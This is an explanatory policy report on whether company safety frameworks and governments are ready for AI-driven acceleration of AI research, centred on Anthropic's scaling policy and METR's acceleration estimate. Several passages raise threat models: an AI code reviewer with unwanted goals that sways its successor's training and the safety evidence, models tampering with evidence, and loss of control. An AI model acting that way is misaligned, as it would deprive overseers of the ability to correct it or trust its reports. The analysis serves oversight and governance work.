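# Whether Company Safety Frameworks and Government Bodies Are Ready for Accelerated AI Development

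## What accelerated AI development is and what it asks of institutions

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code automates a little of this work, while a company whose AI agents (programs that pursue a task for hours with little supervision) write and run experiments overnight automates much more. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described something similar in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

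Good's argument stayed hypothetical for decades. Then in November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at the American AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports this estimate sceptically. Acceleration means an increase in the rate of progress over an earlier baseline, so with a twofold acceleration, progress that used to take two years takes one.

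Several kinds of institution might respond to accelerated AI development. AI companies have published policies for handling dangerous models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws, some governments have founded institutes to test AI systems, and diplomats have negotiated declarations and voluntary commitments. Whether these measures would still work if AI progress sped up depends partly on what is getting faster.

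### From writing code to choosing directions

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of building an AI model as a ladder of four rungs, from the fairly mechanical to the strategic: engineering (writing and fixing code, managing clusters of chips), running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Work on the higher rungs takes more experience and looks harder to automate. It is also harder to measure, and Toner and colleagues knew of no standard tests for the top two rungs.

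The most detailed public evidence on how far AI has advanced is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of work inside the company. Anthropic is describing its own product, and for some of the results, one copy of its model Claude graded another's work.

AI development accelerated first in coding. Until early 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, while engineers mostly directed and reviewed the work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer is unsure what a good answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

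Anthropic tests each new model's ability to run experiments with the same task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, then repeatedly rewrites and times it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. However, Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and much of real research is working out what those should be.

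Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them form hypotheses, test them and share results. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

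The evidence is thinnest on choosing research directions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and showed various models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had picked the better next step. It favoured the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview in 64% in April 2026. The rise between models is informative, but the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the sample contains only moments where the human choice left room for improvement. Picking the next step in a stalled session is also a much narrower decision than choosing what a laboratory should work on next year.

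An OpenAI employee has said that the company largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people still directing the experiments (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that by Anthropic's own count, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

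More capable AI can do more of the research, which in turn produces more capable AI. According to GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, but a company can run many copies of an AI system that does research in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on what stays scarce. Toner and colleagues describe an explosive scenario, in which each gain helps automate more of the work, and one in which progress slows because the research yields too little to drive further gains. They also apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI made four-fifths of the work instantaneous while people did the remaining fifth at their old speed, the work as a whole would go five times as fast, and improving the automated part further could not make it any faster. Progress might also keep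 creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, which would replenish the human share.

The workshop participants did not agree on which of these to expect, and they doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because each camp can explain away unwelcome results. For example, when a model has trouble using a mouse and keyboard, one observer might conclude that it lacks general intelligence, while another might blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. Institutions may therefore have to act before anyone can tell which camp is right.

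### Faster researchers and faster progress

A company's researchers can become much more productive without its models improving much faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. Both figures measure researcher productivity rather than the rate of progress, which is how much AI capabilities improve per unit of calendar time.

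A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives a way to measure acceleration. Suppose that in a baseline year a developer trains with 3 times as much computing power ("compute") as the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these gains produce a 9-fold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using 9 times the compute with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which squares the yearly factor to about 81 (9 × 9).

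AI assistance does not directly supply more chips, so if compute still grows 3-fold in the year, better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27. On the same figures, that is three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Research effort would probably have to more than triple, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and every later experiment draws on the same limited computing power, as *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out. Linch, a newsletter writer who considers the trend extremely dangerous, concludes that a doubled rate understates how much AI is already speeding up research. A sceptic could reply that the argument also implies that large productivity gains may barely raise the rate of progress.

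The rate of progress matters more to a regulator or a safety team, because it determines what models can do by a given date.

### Why speed is a danger in itself

AI research automation is unusual among the abilities that worry AI developers because its danger is indirect. Unlike helping someone make a biological weapon, making training code run faster hurts nobody in itself, but it can bring other dangers forward. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI research automation alone could speed up capabilities so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

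Safeguards take calendar time to build and test. If one takes six months, the baseline figures above imply a 3-fold gain over that period (the square root of 9), and a doubled rate implies a 9-fold gain. A team can therefore finish on schedule and still be protecting a much stronger model than it planned for. Legislation takes even longer. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, raises the same concern about measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

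Outsiders may also not know that this is happening. Developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. This is one form of internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Toner and colleagues expect that faster research could widen the gap between the best model inside a company and the best one on sale, partly because a company might hold back a model for longer if it gives the company an edge over its rivals. Research could then accelerate enormously with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating in the outside world.

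Small leads may grow as well. If every developer doubles its pace, a three-month lead over a rival becomes worth six months of progress at the old pace. If the leader's better models also speed up its research more than the rival's do, the gap keeps growing. GovAI argues that modest leads could become decisive, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Toner and colleagues also expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even those that dislike the consequences.

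Oversight also becomes harder, because once AI writes code faster than people can read it, human review becomes the bottleneck. The obvious remedy is to have AI do the review, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. But a model reviewing code might, if it had unwanted goals, influence its successor's training and the evidence about whether that successor is safe. The outcome people fear most is loss of control, in which they can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Participants in the Georgetown workshop differed widely on how likely such extreme scenarios are, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

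Some of them also saw reasons to expect a lag between acceleration inside the companies and its effects outside them. Skill at AI research may not transfer readily to biology, manufacturing or politics, where a system might need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much. Governments could use that time if they knew that acceleration had started. A drawback of slowing acceleration is that it would delay the benefits of AI, in medicine and science for instance.

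### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies manage these dangers mainly through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, or of acceleration, that call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is a model's ability to give someone with only a basic technical background significant help with a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards typically include protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model) and measures against misuse by customers. Many frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment or development.

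Company safety frameworks are recent. METR introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in 2024.

Governments then made the practice nearly an industry norm. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety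 framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) promise to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If they cannot, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out these commitments and to share more sensitive detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

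That is a strong promise, but the commitments are voluntary, and they name no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and the duty to assess a model before and during training also applies only "as appropriate". The text contains nothing on AI research automation and leaves open whether using a model inside the company counts as deploying it. The omission of research automation is understandable, since in May 2024 Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, welcomed the commitments at the time but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

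By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six of them (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) listed some form of AI research automation as a danger. Eight contained conditions for halting development.

### Five questions for every institution

A framework, law or institute can deal very well with the risk of biological weapons and still be no help at all with accelerated AI development. The following questions are meant to distinguish readiness for acceleration from readiness for other risks. They apply to companies, legislatures and international bodies.

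1. Does it cover AI research automation and internal deployment? A rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale can miss months of use inside the company, which is where acceleration happens.
2. What sets it off? The trigger might be a test result, a measured rate of progress, a product launch or an official's decision. Good tests barely exist for the upper rungs of the research ladder, so a trigger that relies on them may come late or never.
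3. What must then happen? Publishing a document, tightening security and stopping a training run are very different obligations, and some apparent duties turn out on a close reading to be intentions.
4. Who can enforce it? Where a company writes, interprets and amends its own policy, enforcement rests on its board, its staff and its reputation. A regulator may be able to fine or forbid, but only within the limits of its statute.
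5. Does it have the people, money and access? Most of the relevant evidence sits inside the companies, and Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Legal power is worth little to an agency that cannot see the data or has nobody able to interpret it, and under a twofold acceleration an investigation that lasts a year ends two years of former progress later.

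## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the threshold it met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its capability threshold for AI research automation. A year earlier, its policy would have required security against theft by governments for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. The company had since rewritten the policy, replacing this requirement with a list of plans, a duty to report, and some promises that depend on what competitors do.

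### From a promise to pause to a list of plans

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptably low. If a model's capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, the company would have to stop until it had improved them. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to know what protections would suit models several generations away.

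The 2023 version had no threshold for AI research automation. Anthropic added one in October 2024, in version 2.0, reasoning that AI systems able to speed up AI development might outpace its ability to evaluate them. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, and in version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic attached these safeguards to them:

- AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Such a model needed ASL-3 security, which guards against thieves other than governments, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own.
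- AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It called for at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model's weights.

Anthropic had to show that a new model was well short of the thresholds. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was much of what reaching the threshold would have required, and two weeks later it replaced the whole system.

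Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended Anthropic's promise to keep risk acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The new version dropped the threshold about entry-level researchers, although a separate category for AI systems with opportunities for sabotage partly overlaps with it. Its one test for AI research automation was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

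That wording lasted about five weeks. Readers noted that it could refer to either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. It also said that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, covers the case where growth in computing power slows and AI tools exactly make up for the loss. Progress then continues at its old pace, though it would be far slower without the tools. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because progress may continue as before if the two effects keep offsetting each other. It conceded that the threshold, which is meant to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". This clarification and the earlier one each ruled out a reading under which the company could have crossed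 the threshold sooner. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still lists version 3.4 as current.

### The test in force

Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that one of these is true:

1. Its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. There is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that likely relate to AI research automation.

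For acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

The new rate has to be double the higher of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the fastest rate it has actually seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. If the expected pace is a 9-fold effective scaleup per year but the company once sustained a 12-fold pace, the doubled rate is a 144-fold scaleup per year (12 × 12) rather than an 81-fold one (9 × 9). The three-generation minimum prevents one unusually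 good model from setting the second baseline.

Someone still has to decide which generations owed nothing significant to AI, and that decision can change the baseline considerably. If the company attributes a recent burst of progress to other causes, that burst can become the new baseline, and the rate has to double again from there. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the threshold, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up.

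The test has an advantage over most capability thresholds because it measures how fast models are improving, so it does not need a separate test of how well they choose research directions. It also uses the word "expect", so a company can meet the threshold before it observes a doubling. A company that waited to observe one would always act late, because by the time a faster trend shows up in a new model, the research that produced that model is over. But expectations come from internal forecasts, which outsiders have to take on trust.

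In principle, the threshold covers any field in which very fast progress could upset international security, such as robotics, energy or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, where it thinks AI systems are strongest and progress is easiest to measure. Anthropic also says in the policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences might be sensible. It has not added any, so a company progressing at 1.9 times the old rate has the same formal status as one that has not accelerated.

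### What crossing the threshold sets off

Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the industry address much the same dangers, but they ask for different things.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that a frontier developer be able to argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Fund and complete "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security | Stolen weights would not make even a powerful state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
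| Misuse by customers | Get better at defeating its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try | Even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably |
| Malicious insiders | Log all critical development activity, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems | Even an insider with full access, up to and including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
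| Models with dangerous goals | Assess its models' behaviour and inner workings systematically | The models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, even allowing for the chance that AI systems have tampered with the evidence |

Anthropic's plans describe work to be done rather than the results its recommendations describe, so the company could finish every security project on its list and still be unable to argue that a powerful state could not steal its models. To make that argument, it would probably need security at around the fourth of the five levels that RAND, an American research organisation, has defined for protecting model weights.

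Some of the work was also well under way before November. Anthropic had launched its security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed its goal of matching or beating outside bounty hunters at finding holes in its safeguards. It had built an automated attacker and compared the results with those of people it paid to attack its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. These goals are part of a published roadmap, and nothing on Anthropic's list involves slowing down. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It can revise them, though it says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to reach it.

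### Risk reports and who decides

Anthropic's firmest duty is to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover every public model, along with internal models whose risks from misalignment or AI research automation significantly exceed those in earlier reports. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. If the company determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The model may already have been in use for some time before the determination.

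In each report Anthropic sets out its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It states whether it has crossed any thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It then has to explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to guard the company's public mission. The decision needs approval from both bodies only if it rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting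 the Trust. The Trust gained some powers in April 2026, including the right to demand an outside review, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Employees provide some oversight, since at least 200 of them receive the full risk report and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, saying that rushing had made them worse.

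Anthropic must obtain outside review of any report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for AI research automation. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive an almost complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

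### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and that its own precautions fall short of theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

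These conditions look hard to satisfy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Clear evidence of a safe lead will therefore be scarce. Strong evidence that every competitor is careful will be even scarcer, since one reckless or secretive company is enough to rule it out. The conditions therefore leave out the situation that most needs a rule, a close race in which some companies have weak safeguards.

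### The crossing, in order

News that Anthropic had met the threshold came out in the filings for its stock-market flotation. On 26 October the company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner compared this with the amended versions that followed. On 2 November Anthropic added that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until after the event, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

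Three days later METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. On 9 November Anthropic published the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

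The next day, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card and the filing do not contradict each other, because the system card assesses a single model and the filing is about where the company's research as a whole is heading. Together they expose a gap in the policy. Compulsory outside review and the main promises to delay both depend on a highly capable model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether these provisions apply if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report, so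 in practice the gap matters more for the promises to delay.

Two days after the determination, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had not told investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing them. The forecasts behind the determination are therefore not public. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish more.

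### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures in an essay about slowing AI development. The largest was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz reports that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

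After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

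These steps go well beyond anything on the policy's list of company plans. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. Neither Lotz nor Nolan connects it with the threshold, although it came less than three weeks after the determination. If the threshold did play a part, it did so by influencing the company's leaders, who can still change their minds. Two weeks is a short time in which to discover that a model is untrustworthy, but the delay does at least interrupt the loop in which the company immediately uses each model to work on its successor.

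### Has the policy lost its force?

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes the pledge to pause as the only commitment in the original policy that bound the company. It accuses Anthropic of keeping the pledge only while doing so required little sacrifice, and says the pledge was already gone when Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI and filed to go public.

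Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows Anthropic closely, concludes from its October filing that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The people who decide whether acceleration has become too dangerous therefore run a business that depends on acceleration. Nolan reports that by the time Anthropic's shares began trading, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

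Anthropic's defence draws on its experience with the old policy, which had partly worked. Having to meet ASL-3 pushed the company to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and other developers followed with similar frameworks. But Anthropic found that models tended to approach a threshold without clearly crossing it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the American government had in any case shifted its focus to competitiveness.

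The higher-level requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites RAND's fifth and highest security level, which requires withstanding priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND considers this "currently not possible" and expects it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to ensure it complied, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

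Anthropic's central argument is that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace, while it would lose its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. In June 2026 it extended the argument to a general slowdown, which it thought would need several leading companies in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped too. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever cheats could take the lead.

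The argument that a lone pause makes the world less safe is a serious one, but it applies when rivals are close behind, are less careful, and would not slow down in response. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Staying in front also pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts this, and also accepts that a company in second place can still improve the industry's standards, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if even the best standards are woefully inadequate, spreading them is not worth speeding up the race.

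The November delay weakens the case against acting alone, at least for short pauses, because it shows that one company can slow down by itself. Anthropic delayed for six weeks without waiting for anyone, and Amodei regards that as very substantial in so close a race. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much a delay hurts a company. Six weeks is also far from an open-ended stop.

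The old promise is also easy to overrate, because Anthropic wrote it, could change it, and did so before acceleration tested it. If version 2.2 had still been in force in November, the future models behind the determination would probably have needed ASL-4 security, a standard the company had never fully defined. Anthropic might well have rewritten the rule then, but it would have had to do so in public, with the threshold already crossed and its reasons open to attack. Under version 3.4, it could cross the threshold and continue without breaking or amending the policy, so the policy no longer works as a brake. It still requires the company to assess acceleration and report on it.

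Anthropic is closer to its critics on the remedy than their dispute suggests. It writes in the policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

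## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

No third party can yet decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough, but Anthropic has let METR measure acceleration from inside the company. METR used unpublished data and could tell the public part of what it found, though it could not order Anthropic to do anything. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, five days before Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold.

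### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on the company's own numbers.

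METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units of text by which companies meter model use), most of which METR spent on data analysis. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It therefore has no fee to lose, but it does depend on companies continuing to give it access. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

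Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

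Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it neither vetoed nor redacted it. That review drew only on the company's internal risk report, so it contained much less that Anthropic might want to withhold.

### How METR measured the pace

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. This composite index puts results from many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale, so it can still distinguish between models that answer nearly every question on a single benchmark correctly.

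The later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval accounts for scatter in the data but assumes the method is right. METR also tried other reasonable methods, which gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so at the low end the choice of method matters more than the scatter. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

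METR judged overall that Anthropic is likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear standard of success. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) omits this limit and says the company is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year.

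METR's comparison of slopes assumes that a point on the index stands for the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which nobody can check directly. The data may show both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. METR argues against a jump alone. The difference matters because a steeper slope keeps adding to a company's progress every month, while a jump adds to it only once.

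Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The strongest published evidence for acceleration therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

### Why a change of pace shows up late

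METR published its estimate thirteen months after the point at which it thinks the slope changed. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because the early effect of such a change is smaller than the ordinary differences between versions of a model. dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the change. At those rates, a model one month after the change would be only roughly 1.2 points above the old trend. Some pairs of models on the chart with the same date differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, and dprkay takes these to be versions of the same underlying model.

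After six months the lead would be about 7 points, which is easy to detect. But a company may have finished only a few models by then, and one strong model could be a lucky jump. An analyst needs several later models that stay on the new trend line to distinguish a lasting change in the trend from a single jump.

Epoch AI faces the same problem when it tests for acceleration across the industry. It compares a straight line with a line that can break and with several curves that steepen gradually. The test for a break penalizes each extra parameter, so it favors a bent line only if that line fits much better than a straight one, which is seldom the case with only a handful of recent points. A regulator that waits for statistical confirmation would act perhaps half a year or a year late.

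### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If this means 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

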